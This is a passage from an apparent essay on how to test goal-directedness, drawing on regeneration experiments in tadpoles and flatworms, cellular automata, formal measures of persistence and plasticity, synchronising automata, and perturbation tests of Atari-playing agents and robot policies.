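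The fourth drug often left parts of the cartilage missing. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make missing pieces. As with Hörstadius's upper halves, the basin of attraction is limited, and here it seems to include tadpoles with deformed cartilage but not those with missing cartilage.

Missing material doesn't explain every failure. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. At stage 45, both drugs had bent a cartilage in the floor of the mouth to a similar degree. By stage 49, the thioridazine group no longer differed significantly from untreated tadpoles on this measure, while the ivermectin group had worsened. The ivermectin group's eyes looked normal at first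 but later became abnormal.

Ivermectin also left tadpoles with too few nerves in the head and tail, whereas thioridazine gave them too many. Earlier work had shown that tadpoles treated with ivermectin can grow extra nerves after surgery. Jones and colleagues therefore suspect that these animals can repair themselves but that the deformity does not trigger the repair.

Even in the thioridazine group, parts of the face recovered separately. One muscle returned to normal although the cartilage beside it did not fully recover. Many local corrections would explain this at least as well as a single correction of the whole face. The shape measurements come from one run of the experiment, with 24 to 30 animals per group for the eyes, mouth and cartilage, and 15 to 25 for the muscles. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected once it no longer differed significantly from the untreated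 group. This rule is risky because a smaller sample makes real differences harder to detect, so recovery looks more complete.

Some convergence happens without any treatment. *Recovery of shape and size in a developing organ pair*, a study of inner ears in embryos, found that the left and right ears differ at first and become more alike as they grow. Environmental stress increased the early difference, but the ears still ended up symmetrical.

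### The same form by other means

In the 1940s, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Their cells were larger than usual, but the newts were about the normal size because they had fewer cells. Their kidney tubules were also about the normal size. Several cells normally join to form the wall of a tubule, but Levin points out in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that when the cells were huge, a single cell bent round on itself and formed the wall alone.

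In terms of Powers's test, the width of the tubule behaves like a controlled variable, and the number of cells behaves like the action that keeps the width steady. But the last step of the test requires trying to block the newt's means of sensing the width, which Fankhauser did not do. Something outside the tubule, such as the surrounding tissue, could limit its width instead.

In 2019, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported keeping flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium leaves cells, and the worms' heads soon disintegrated. While still in the solution, the worms grew new heads that could tolerate it.

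The researchers compared gene activity in ordinary and adapted heads and used the differences to predict which drugs would affect survival in barium. Drugs that block chloride or calcium channels allowed ordinary heads to survive barium. Blocking TRPM channels made adapted heads vulnerable to it.

Levin finds this remarkable because flatworms are unlikely to have met barium in their evolutionary past, so their cells had to find a suitable response among thousands of genes. But the cells may not have needed to search, because barium overexcites nerve cells and a general response to overexcitation could have worked against it. The new heads had different physiology from the old ones, so they reach the target only if the target set includes any working head, not just heads identical to the original.

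### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Flatworms of this species normally reproduce by tearing themselves in two, and each piece grows whatever it lacks. A trunk without a head or tail grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues changed this outcome by disturbing electrical signals between cells (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017).

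Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, and the voltage varies from one region of the body to another. Gap junctions, which are channels between neighbouring cells, let charged particles pass and so help to shape this pattern. The experiment had four steps:

1. Cut off a worm's head and tail.
2. Within 30 minutes, put the trunk in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and keep it there for three days.
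3. Move the trunk to plain spring water, where the octanol leaves its tissues within a day. Count the heads on day 21.
4. Cut the worm again in plain water and repeat the count.

After the first round, 25 per cent of the worms had two heads, one at each end, and 72 per cent looked normal. The few others had radial bodies and no eyes. When the researchers cut 100 two-headed worms again, all of them regrew two heads. The researchers could repeat this for months, until the worms were too small to cut. Two-headed worms that divided naturally also produced two-headed offspring.

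Durant and colleagues at first assumed that the treatment had not worked on the normal-looking worms. But when they cut 155 of these worms in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads. Before the cut, the worms' tissues, stem cell distribution and activity in the main genes that mark the head and tail were all normal. A voltage-sensitive dye did show a difference from untreated worms, although the dye reached only the outermost layers of cells. So even though these worms had one head, they differed from untreated worms in what they would build after the next injury.

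If a quarter of the single-headed worms switch at every cut, a group of 100 will contain about 25 two-headed worms after the treatment, 44 after one more cut and 58 after two. Two-headed worms do not switch back without further treatment. The altered single-headed worms seem to be in a state from which they can regrow either one head or two, with fixed odds. They do not seem to store a plan for two heads, since most of them regrow only one.

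Octanol could even reverse development that had already begun. In another experiment, the researchers let trunks regrow in water for two days, by which time a gene that marks the tail was active at the rear of all ten worms they examined. They then applied octanol for three days, after which the marker was no longer visible in 30 per cent of the worms and was weaker in another 30 per cent.

Two-headed worms could also be reset to regrow a single head. The researchers cut them and soaked the pieces in SCH-28080, a drug that alters the voltage pattern by blocking an ion pump.

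### What a changed endpoint adds

A half-embryo that grows into a whole larva shows that different starts can lead to the same end, but it doesn't show what determines that end. A whole larva may be the only form the embryo's machinery can settle into, just as a marble in a simple bowl can rest only at the bottom. That can't be true of the number of heads in flatworms, because worms with the same genes reliably regrow one head or two, depending on what happened to them weeks earlier.

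The new end state also has to pass the equifinality test. The two-headed worms reached the same unusual form after repeated cuts, long after the drug had gone. A drug that merely damaged the worms might have produced various malformed bodies, and one that blocked regrowth would have left stumps. A tester whose target set was "one head and one tail" would have recorded 100 failures out of 100 and missed that the worms kept returning to the same form.

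The octanol treatment is an unusual target perturbation because whatever fixes a worm's form is inside the worm, whereas a tester can move a robot's dock to another room without touching the robot. The experiment therefore depends on changing the endpoint while leaving the machinery for building heads and tails intact. The well-formed second heads suggest that the octanol did this.

The same drug had a less lasting effect on another species. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell and colleagues put tail-end pieces of the flatworm *Girardia dorotocephala* in octanol. Some grew heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, but over the next few weeks these heads changed back to the normal *Girardia* shape. Both species had the wrong anatomy at first, so a tester who looked only once, soon after the worms had regrown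 their heads, could not have told that the endpoint had changed only in *Dugesia*.

A changed endpoint still doesn't prove that the worm contains a description of its body. The two-headed form may be a second stable state that was there all along. In a bowl with two hollows separated by a ridge, a hard push can send a marble from one hollow into the other, and the marble then returns to the second hollow after small nudges. Durant and colleagues themselves describe the voltage pattern as a switch with more than one stable setting.

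Several other treatments lead to the same few forms, which supports this reading. The review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that ivermectin can also produce two heads if the water contains enough chloride, and that SCH-28080 can produce worms with no head. Drugs that disturb serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine signalling can produce both forms. Evidence for a stored description would be stronger if experimenters could systematically specify many different bodies, as a thermostat's dial can set many different temperatures.

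Two-headed worms may stay two-headed simply because the middle of such a worm lies between two heads, and so may contain no signal for either wound to grow a tail. This explanation works less well for the altered single-headed worms, which had ordinary tails with ordinary tail markers. These worms are the best evidence that the state governing future growth can differ from the body's present form. They also support Rama's view that some biological goals go beyond self-maintenance, because a worm that has only ever had one head is not restoring anything when it grows two.

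### Models whose workings are known

Computer models make useful controls because their builders know what they put in, whereas nobody can list everything inside a flatworm that might represent its form.

In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained neural cellular automata, grids in which every cell runs the same small neural network and receives information only from its immediate neighbours. A single live cell had to grow into a target picture, such as a lizard. The training program compared the result with the target after 64 to 96 steps and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

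The first automata could grow a picture of a lizard, but many could not maintain it. When they ran for longer, some pictures dissolved and others kept spreading. The researchers made the lizard stable by starting some of the training runs from finished pictures. These automata could repair some damage, but not reliably. When the researchers then erased patches of finished pictures during training, the automata recovered much better.

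An automaton that grows a perfect lizard may therefore be unable to repair one, and observing undisturbed growth won't reveal this. How well it recovers depends partly on the damage it was trained to repair. Natural selection could have similarly shaped regeneration in *Dugesia*, whose ancestors had to rebuild themselves each time they reproduced by tearing in two.

The trained automaton stores its target, a picture of a lizard, only implicitly, in the network weights that also control how cells grow and repair damage. In 2022, Shyam Sudhakaran and colleagues gave some automata a separate input that specifies the goal, so a user could change what the cells did without retraining them. Both kinds of automaton can recover from damage, but only the second has a separate goal input, so recovery alone doesn't show that a system has one.

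Cool and colleagues (2026) disturbed four Lenia patterns that had not been trained or given a repair mechanism or a target. Three of them tended to turn away from hidden regions. In those three, the spots where a small blind patch caused the sharpest turns were next to spots where it killed the pattern or stopped it from recovering. In the fourth, the lethal spots covered most of the front, so the pattern usually died before it could turn.

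To score recovery, the researchers listed each pattern's active cell values from highest to lowest and compared the list with a typical one for that pattern. They counted a pattern as recovered if the average difference over five frames fell within the range seen in undisturbed patterns. This method ignores position and heading, as they intended, but it also ignores where the values are within the pattern, so a scrambled pattern with the right values would pass. They acknowledge that different shapes can have identical lists, but report that the measure reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

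Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin looked for similar abilities in sorting algorithms, which put numbers in order. In their 2025 study in *Adaptive Behavior*, each number followed its own rule for when to swap places with another, with no central program. They also "froze" some numbers, which kept them from moving normally. These arrays tolerated the faults better than conventional versions of the algorithms did.

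The arrays sometimes became less ordered before they became more ordered. Zhang and colleagues compared this to delayed gratification, in which an animal moves away from a reward to reach it later. With two of the three algorithms, this effect increased when the researchers froze more numbers.

A temporary loss of order can also come from the way a tester measures order. Take the array 2, 4, 1, 3, and measure order by counting the neighbouring pairs that are the right way round. The simplest rule is to swap two neighbours whenever the larger one comes first:

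| Array | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 |

The score falls after the first swap even though every swap corrects a mistake, so the drop does not involve sacrificing anything for a later gain. The effect is larger when more numbers are frozen, which shows that obstacles change the route, but they would also change it if each number were always moved by the same rule.

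### Levin's interpretation and its critics

Levin describes morphogenesis as navigation through *morphospace*, an imaginary space where each point is a possible anatomy. The "target morphology" is the form at which growth and remodelling stop. On his account, cells connected by bioelectric signals can collectively detect and reduce departures from this form. The voltage pattern serves as a memory of the target, and an experimenter can edit that pattern without editing the genes. After the 2017 experiment, Levin said that the target morphology "can be edited to diverge from the current anatomy", as The Scientist's *Flatworms Synapses Steer Body Shape* reported.

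He reads the tadpole experiments in the same way. *Bioelectric networks* describes the facial organs as travelling by new paths and over different distances "as needed", so that they reach the right region of morphospace from several starting positions. It also describes them as getting past local minima, where every small change makes things worse although a better form exists further away. A less competent navigator would get stuck there, as James's iron filings do against the card. But the tadpole results do not show that the organs had to get past local minima, because an organ that moved steadily towards its normal position would also take a new path.

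The philosopher James DiFrisco and the biologist Richard Gawne reject this style of explanation more generally in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They criticise the view that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this view can advance experimental research. They think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection and operate at several scales explain the same phenomena better.

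The first part of this criticism does not fit Levin's experiments well, because they are about mechanisms involving particular ion pumps, channels and gap junctions. The charge that talk of agency does not help research is more serious. Levin's side can point out that Durant and colleagues set out to test whether voltage patterns act as a memory, and found altered worms that other researchers might have discarded as unaffected. But a biologist who thought only in terms of feedback and switches could have done the same experiment, since a switch also keeps its setting.

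Defenders of biological agency reply that something can be real even though it arises from mechanisms, as freezing arises from interactions between molecules. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that finding a mechanism disproves agency. It is a weaker answer to the charge that agency is a useless idea, because physicists can use the theory of freezing to predict when a liquid will freeze, while biologists have yet to use the idea of agency to make predictions of that kind about anatomy.

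DiFrisco also objects to the word "agency". Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports his view that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. *A Matter of Time* defends a theory of agency but agrees that returning to an attractor is not enough for agency, since flames and hurricanes can also be stable.

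In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) suggest separating the question about goals from the one about minds by distinguishing being goal-directed from having a goal. They argue that biologists should describe goal-directed activity before deciding what explains it. Blood clotting is one of their examples. Platelets have no receptor for injuries, but they respond to a short sequence in collagen, a protein they normally touch only when a blood vessel is damaged. This marker makes clotting reliable but also makes mistakes possible, because a clot can form where there is no wound.

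Facial repair may depend on markers too. If ivermectin removes the marker that normally starts repair, perhaps by reducing the nerves, the tadpole's face will stay deformed even though its cells could still fix it. On Levin's account, the drug could instead have changed the target. Jones and colleagues found that one measure of the jaw got worse in every tadpole treated with ivermectin, which could happen in either case. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by displacing these tadpoles' jaws in several directions. If the target has changed, the jaws should return to the same abnormal position, but if repair has failed to start, they should stay roughly where the experimenter put them.

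## Turning convergence into a number

In the experiments on tadpoles and flatworms, researchers counted how many animals reached a given form. These counts leave out how directly each animal got there and how often something with no goal would have got there by luck. Lee and McShea proposed a measure of persistence, which accounts for luck, and a measure of plasticity, which accounts for directness.

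### Lee and McShea's measures

Their measure of persistence compares a system's moves with those of something that moves at random:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the number of moves the tester recorded, and G is the number that took the system closer to the goal. R is the chance that a random move from the same place would have done so. P is about 0 for a random mover and 1 for a system that never moves away from the goal. On an open line, half of all random moves go towards the goal, so R is 0.5. A system that makes 52 out of 100 moves towards the goal has a P of 0.04.

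R depends on the surroundings. If there is food in the middle of a dish, a bacterium at the edge will tend to move towards it whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks most other directions. With R fixed at 0.5, the formula would exaggerate the bacterium's persistence. On a walled grid, Lee and McShea calculate R for each location. An object in open space on the same row as the goal has four possible moves, only one of which helps, so R is 0.25. In the corner farthest from the goal, both possible moves help, so a random mover would do as well as a perfect pursuer. R is 1 there, and P is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

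For plasticity, a tester could simply count the starting points from which the system arrives. The trouble is that a random walk on a line or a flat surface also reaches any given point eventually, if nothing blocks or repels it. So Lee and McShea measure how much longer the journey becomes when the system starts further away:

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of the best-fit line on a graph of path length against starting distance. If a system always goes straight to the goal, each extra centimetre of starting distance adds a centimetre to its path, and Q is 1. If each extra centimetre adds four, Q is 0.25.

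### Swimming bacteria and a fingertip

Lee and McShea tried both measures on recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them increased steadily towards one end. The bacteria swam in straight runs, turned in random directions between runs, and made longer runs when the concentration around them was rising.

The researchers divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one band, 13,283 of 25,808 moves were up the gradient, which gives a P of 0.03. In most of the channel P was about 0.04, so the bacteria were only slightly more likely to move towards the attractant than away from it.

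To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. Q was 0.714 for one line and 0.502 for another line further up the gradient.

They also tested a person, who had to use touch to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The subject began each of 40 runs at the centre of a grid drawn on the plate and moved one finger along the grid lines. P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 30 centimetres. It was highest within roughly 10 centimetres of the source, where the subject could feel the heat. Q was only 0.176.

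The person scored higher than the bacteria on persistence but much lower on plasticity. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two, because the scores describe a particular system in a particular setting. A person in the bacteria's chemical gradient, for example, would not be looking for food. The bacterial scores also combine many individuals, whereas the human scores come from one person's repeated attempts.

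The two experiments used different perturbations. The bacteria started in different places while the gradient stayed fixed. The person always started in the same place while the experimenters moved the heat source (a target perturbation).

Lee and McShea take the results as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The bacterial figures are weak support for this because they are barely consistent with each other. A bacterium that makes 52 moves forward for every 48 back has a net gain of four moves in every 100. If its moves are all about the same length, its path should be about 25 times as long as its starting distance, which would make Q about 0.04, not 0.7.

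The likely explanation is that most bacteria never reached the finishing line while the camera followed them, and the ones that did had unusually direct paths. Lee and McShea mention this selection but see no reason for it to bias the slope. The human data, which lack this selection because every run ended at the heat source, suggest that it did. The subject made 566 of 917 moves towards the source, a net gain of about 0.23 steps per move, which is fairly close to the measured Q of 0.176.

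Both measures also require the tester to know where the goal is, whereas measures based on utility functions can compare several possible goals. Lee and McShea designed theirs for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they offer no cut-off above which a system counts as having a goal. A cut-off would be hard to place, because a marble released in a bowl of honey rolls slowly and directly to the bottom, so it would score 1 on both measures, higher than the bacteria and the person.

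### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a definition we could use to decide which systems to score. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system includes everything involved in the process, so if builders, bricks and a blueprint are sealed in a chamber with enough food, the optimizing system is the whole chamber. Its target set is all the arrangements that contain the finished house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

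Requiring a small target set excludes a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the water was already there, so the target set is as large as the basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't go back in. A satellite in orbit fails the test for a different reason, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope stops it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system withstand more kinds of perturbation, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore puts both systems on a continuous scale, much as McShea did with the marble and the torpedo.

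*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, takes a similar view. It accepts that simple attractors are optimizers, if boring ones, and reserves the interesting cases for agents. It also warns that someone could call any outcome the target. A tester can prevent this by fixing the target set before the first run.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², each time subtracting a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still returns to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after similar interference.

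The essay's program does not work from every first guess, although the essay says that any number will do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, whose square is also two. A guess of 30 overshoots by more at each step, like the torpedo that corrects too strongly. A tester who tried only guesses between 1 and 15 would see the program succeed every time.

Vanessa Kosoy made two objections in a review of the essay, which won a prize in the *2020 Review* on the forum LessWrong. One is that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant. If a push leaves a system inside its basin of attraction, the system will reach the target set anyway, and if the push takes it outside, the definition does not imply that it will.

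Kosoy's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. For her, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She argues that without this condition, a theory of the risks from optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, though these problems need very different solutions.

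This is a good reason not to call every optimizing system an agent, but it would be too strict as a condition for goal-directedness. It would exclude a homing torpedo, which works only if somebody has wired its rudder correctly. Ashby's homeostat comes closer to what Kosoy wants, since it could find new settings after an operator reversed a connection.

### Three policies on a grid

A grid of five by five cells is small enough to work through completely. Columns run from 1 to 5 from left to right, rows run from 1 to 5 from bottom to top, and the goal is the top right corner, (5,5). A move into the outer wall has no effect. Consider three policies:

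- The script moves right four times and then up four times, whatever happens.
- The lookup table stores one move for each cell: right in columns 1 to 4, up in column 5, and stay put in the corner.
- The goal reader senses its own position and the goal's. It moves sideways to the goal's column, then up or down to the goal.

The script takes no sensory input, but it reaches the corner from all 24 other cells. From (2,3), for example, the first three moves take it to the right-hand wall and the fourth has no effect. The next two take it to the top, and the last two have no effect. Programs that replay a memorised sequence of moves in Atari games can look skilled for a similar reason.

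Suppose the tester pushes each policy one cell to the left after its fourth move and checks its position after nine moves. The script is in column 5 when it is pushed and has no more moves to the right, so it ends at (4,5). In a separate test, the tester moves the goal to the centre and ends each run as soon as the policy enters it. The script succeeds only from (1,3) and (2,3), because from those cells it happens to cross the centre on its way to the wall.

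| Perturbation | Script | Lookup table | Goal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in each of the other cells | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Push one cell left after the fourth move | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Move the goal to the centre | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

While the goal is in the corner, the lookup table and the goal reader make the same move in every cell, so changing the start or pushing the agent can't distinguish them. Moving the goal can, because the lookup table still heads for the corner.

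The result is not specific to the centre. The goal reader succeeds in all 600 combinations of a start and a different goal cell, while the script and the lookup table each succeed in 100.

Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target while leaving it just as robust. The goal reader is retargetable because changing the two numbers that specify the goal's position is enough. Making the lookup table take the shortest routes to the centre would require rewriting 13 of its 25 entries.

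Kosoy is right that perturbations add nothing to the definition if the tester counts full states, because a push then just produces another starting state. The script's full state is the cell it is in and the number of moves it has already made. With 25 cells and between zero and eight moves made, there are 225 such states, and the script reaches the corner from only 85 of them. All 25 fresh starts are among the 85, but after four moves only the five cells in column 5 are. The push to the left therefore takes the script out of its basin, even though it would have reached the corner from a fresh start in the same cell. A tester who looks only at the cell would miss this difference without both kinds of perturbation.

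In the ordinary runs, if the tester ignores moves that a wall blocks, every move takes the script closer to the corner by a shortest route. The script therefore scores the maximum of 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures, P and Q. The push doesn't lower P, because each step up column 4 still brings the script closer to the corner, even though it never gets there. The push doesn't lower Q either if the tester follows the bacterial procedure and uses only runs that reach the corner, because no pushed run does.

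P falls when the goal moves to the centre. Only 30 of the script's 88 moves (0.34) then go towards the goal, compared with about 0.56 for random moves from the same cells, so P is about −0.48. If the goal had been moved between runs, as in the experiment with the hidden heat source, P would have shown that the script was not seeking it.

The goal reader passes every test in the table, but it doesn't learn. If somebody swaps its controls so that "right" moves it left, it gets stuck against the left-hand wall and reaches the corner only if it starts in one of the four other cells in column 5. An agent that Kosoy would accept would notice the effect of its moves and change them.

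### Synchronising words

Computer scientists have studied blind scripts like this one for decades. They describe a system as an automaton, which has a finite set of states, Q, and a set of letters. Each letter takes each state to one particular next state. A word is a sequence of letters, and δ(Q, w) is the set of states in which the automaton might be after the word w if it could have started anywhere. A word is synchronising, also called a reset word, if

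|δ(Q, w)| = 1

as Szykuła (2026), in *Synchronizing Automata*, defines it. This means that the automaton ends in the same state wherever it started.

On the grid, the states are the 25 cells and the letters are the moves. Someone who doesn't know where the script started can rule out column 1 after one move to the right, which leaves 20 possible cells. The next three moves leave 15, 10 and 5, and the four moves up leave 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only the walls bring different starts together. If the grid wrapped round, so that a move off the right-hand edge led back to the left, two different starts would always stay apart and no script could be synchronising.

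Blind convergence is useful when sensing is expensive. *Primitive sets of nonnegative matrices and synchronizing automata* (2016), for example, describes a machine that has to turn a part to a desired orientation without sensors. A suitable sequence of actions works whatever the part's starting position. *Between primitive and 2-transitive* (2015) mentions the alternative of equipping the robot with vision.

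Reset words are also common. If an automaton has two letters, each sending every state to a state chosen at random, and the number of states, n, is large, it almost certainly has a reset word. Szykuła reports a recent proof by Chapuy and Perarnau that the shortest one is usually no longer than a constant times √n log n. Under the Černý conjecture, which Szykuła lists as open, any automaton with a reset word has one of at most (n − 1)² letters. For the grid, that limit would be 576 letters, but eight are enough.

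These results show that the grid is not an unusual case. They do not show that blind scripts would work in most places where people test AI agents, because real surroundings are not random automata. For example, moving a robot a metre to the left usually leaves two starting positions as far apart as before. The tester should look for anything in the surroundings that could bring different starts together, such as a wall, a slope or a narrow corridor.

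The end state can also be somewhere other than a corner. If every state of an automaton can be reached from every other, adding letters to the end of a reset word can bring the automaton to any chosen state. For example, adding two moves left and two moves down to the script makes it end at the centre of the grid from all 25 starting cells.

A blind script can also recover from being pushed. Suppose the original script restarts whenever it finishes. After the push to the left, it reaches (4,5) on its eighth move and the corner on its ninth. It now scores 24 out of 24 on the push, the same as the lookup table. A repeated reset word recovers from any finite number of pushes, because the first full repetition after the last push leads to the same state from any starting state.

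Recovering from a push therefore doesn't prove that a system has a closed loop. Blocking the system's sensory input, as in the last step of Powers's test, is a better check. If the tester stops the lookup table from sensing which cell it is in, the table can no longer select the right move, but the repeated script carries on as before.

### What a score depends on

The same policy can score anything from 0 to 100 per cent on this grid, depending on the range of perturbations, the size of the target set, the chance baseline and the time limit.

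Pushing the original script one cell left after its fourth move makes it fail from every start. Pushing it one cell down at the same point makes no difference, because it still has four upward moves left. The direction of the push matters, as does the direction of a cut to a sea urchin embryo, so a tester who only pushed down would call the script perfectly persistent.

The script would also reach the target despite the push to the left if the target set were the four cells nearest the corner, since it stops at (4,5). But enlarging the target set makes success by luck more likely. A random mover that is equally likely to start in any of the 25 cells has a 4 per cent chance of being in the corner after any given number of moves, and a 16 per cent chance of being in the block of four.

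The lookup table has a perfect record from different starts, compared with 4 per cent for the random mover. But the best blind script also has a perfect record, so the lookup table's record is no evidence that it senses anything. Where a good script exists, it is the fairer baseline for a claim about closed-loop control. Powers used another baseline when he calculated how far a soldier's arm would move if the soldier did nothing.

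The time limit matters most after a perturbation. With a limit of nine moves, the lookup table still reaches the corner from all 24 starts after the push to the left. With a limit of eight, it fails from (1,1), which is eight moves from the corner even without the push. The repeated script goes from 24 successes to none when the limit drops from nine to eight. A limit can also be too generous. If there is no limit and each run ends on arrival, even the random mover is certain to succeed.

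A physical system can also leave its target set if it runs for too long. Flint points out that the builders in the sealed chamber will eventually run out of food, and that the house will fall down. As one remedy, Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends towards its target set up to time T.

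## Perturbing trained agents: new starts, slips and unfamiliar states

On the five-by-five grid, a blind script reached the corner from every start and failed as soon as the tester pushed it left. Researchers who trained agents to play Atari games in the 2010s had the same problem. Their standard test, the Arcade Learning Environment, was a collection of about 60 games. Each game always began in the same state, and the same actions had the same results, so an agent could do well by memorising a good sequence of actions.

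### A program that memorised Atari games

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how far memorising could go with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the score that each one earned. It then repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random action in case something better turns up. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix. A deep Q-network, or DQN, averaged only 3,501. (A DQN is a neural network that looks at the last few frames of the game and estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to.)

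The researchers then made the controls unreliable. At every time step, the game had a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They called these "sticky actions".

| Game | Brute, reliable controls | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, reliable controls | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
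| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

A memorised sequence works only if its actions take effect on time. If it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about one in 300. After the first delay, the Brute may reach a situation its records do not cover, whereas DQN picks its next action from what is on the screen.

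Machado and colleagues got these figures by training each agent again with sticky actions switched on, not by disturbing finished agents, so DQN had plenty of practice with sticky actions. They also reproduce a 2015 experiment in which Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone did disturb finished agents. Agents trained in unchanging games got much worse after even mild disturbances. Agents trained with some randomness held up better but scored lower when nothing disturbed them.

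Other researchers had tried to prevent memorising by varying the start. Some made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, and others started it from a position in a human's game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under both schemes. The game is as predictable as before once it is under way, so a program can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway, doing nothing at the beginning has no effect.

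Slips expose memorising better, but the kind of slip matters. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, and one wrong hop at the edge costs a life. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would cause deaths that no agent could avoid. With sticky actions, where the previous action sometimes repeats in place of the chosen one, an agent near the edge can choose to do nothing in advance, and the previous action will very probably have stopped before it can cause a wrong hop.

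### States the agent could never have reached

Another way to rule out memorising is to start the agent somewhere it cannot have been. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the states of a game into three groups:

- On-policy states are the ones an agent meets when it plays in its own way from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are ones it could reach by playing differently.
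- Unreachable states make sense under the rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start.

An agent may have passed through off-policy states while it was exploring during training. Only unreachable states are certain to be new to it.

The researchers used a copy of the Atari game Amidar that let them edit the board. In Amidar, the player moves along a network of 88 line segments, fills in each one by crossing it, and avoids five enemies. They produced off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game, or by giving it a game that a human or another agent had begun. They produced unreachable states by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, filling in some segments before the game began, or putting the player in a different place.

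A trained DQN earned only about a tenth of its normal reward when one segment was already filled in, even though this put it slightly closer to completing the level. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment.

To check whether the edited games were just harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each edited version. Agents trained with some segments filled in earned 77 per cent of the original agent's normal reward, and those trained with a random starting place earned 90 per cent. Good play was therefore possible in the two conditions where the original agent did worst. With enemies removed, however, even the new agents earned only 14 per cent, so a low score in that condition would be weak evidence about the original agent.

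Training for longer made the agents slightly worse at coping with changes. The best remedy was to begin every training game with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the reward in games that humans had begun and in all the unreachable conditions. Random actions cannot lead to an unreachable state, so the more varied experience had made the agents better at situations they had never met.

### Robot arms in unfamiliar positions

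Researchers now run similar tests on robots. Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, on which good models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. The objects' positions differ so little between the two that a person can barely see the difference.

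When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, success rates fell from over 90 per cent to nearly zero. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, worked up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to reach for where the object used to be, even when the researchers had removed it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and the robot arm's starting position. Changing the arm's starting position is a pure start perturbation, because the task and the objects stay the same. It cut π0's success rate from 94 per cent to about 6 per cent.

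They also perturbed the target by changing the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero because the models usually went for the original object. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one.

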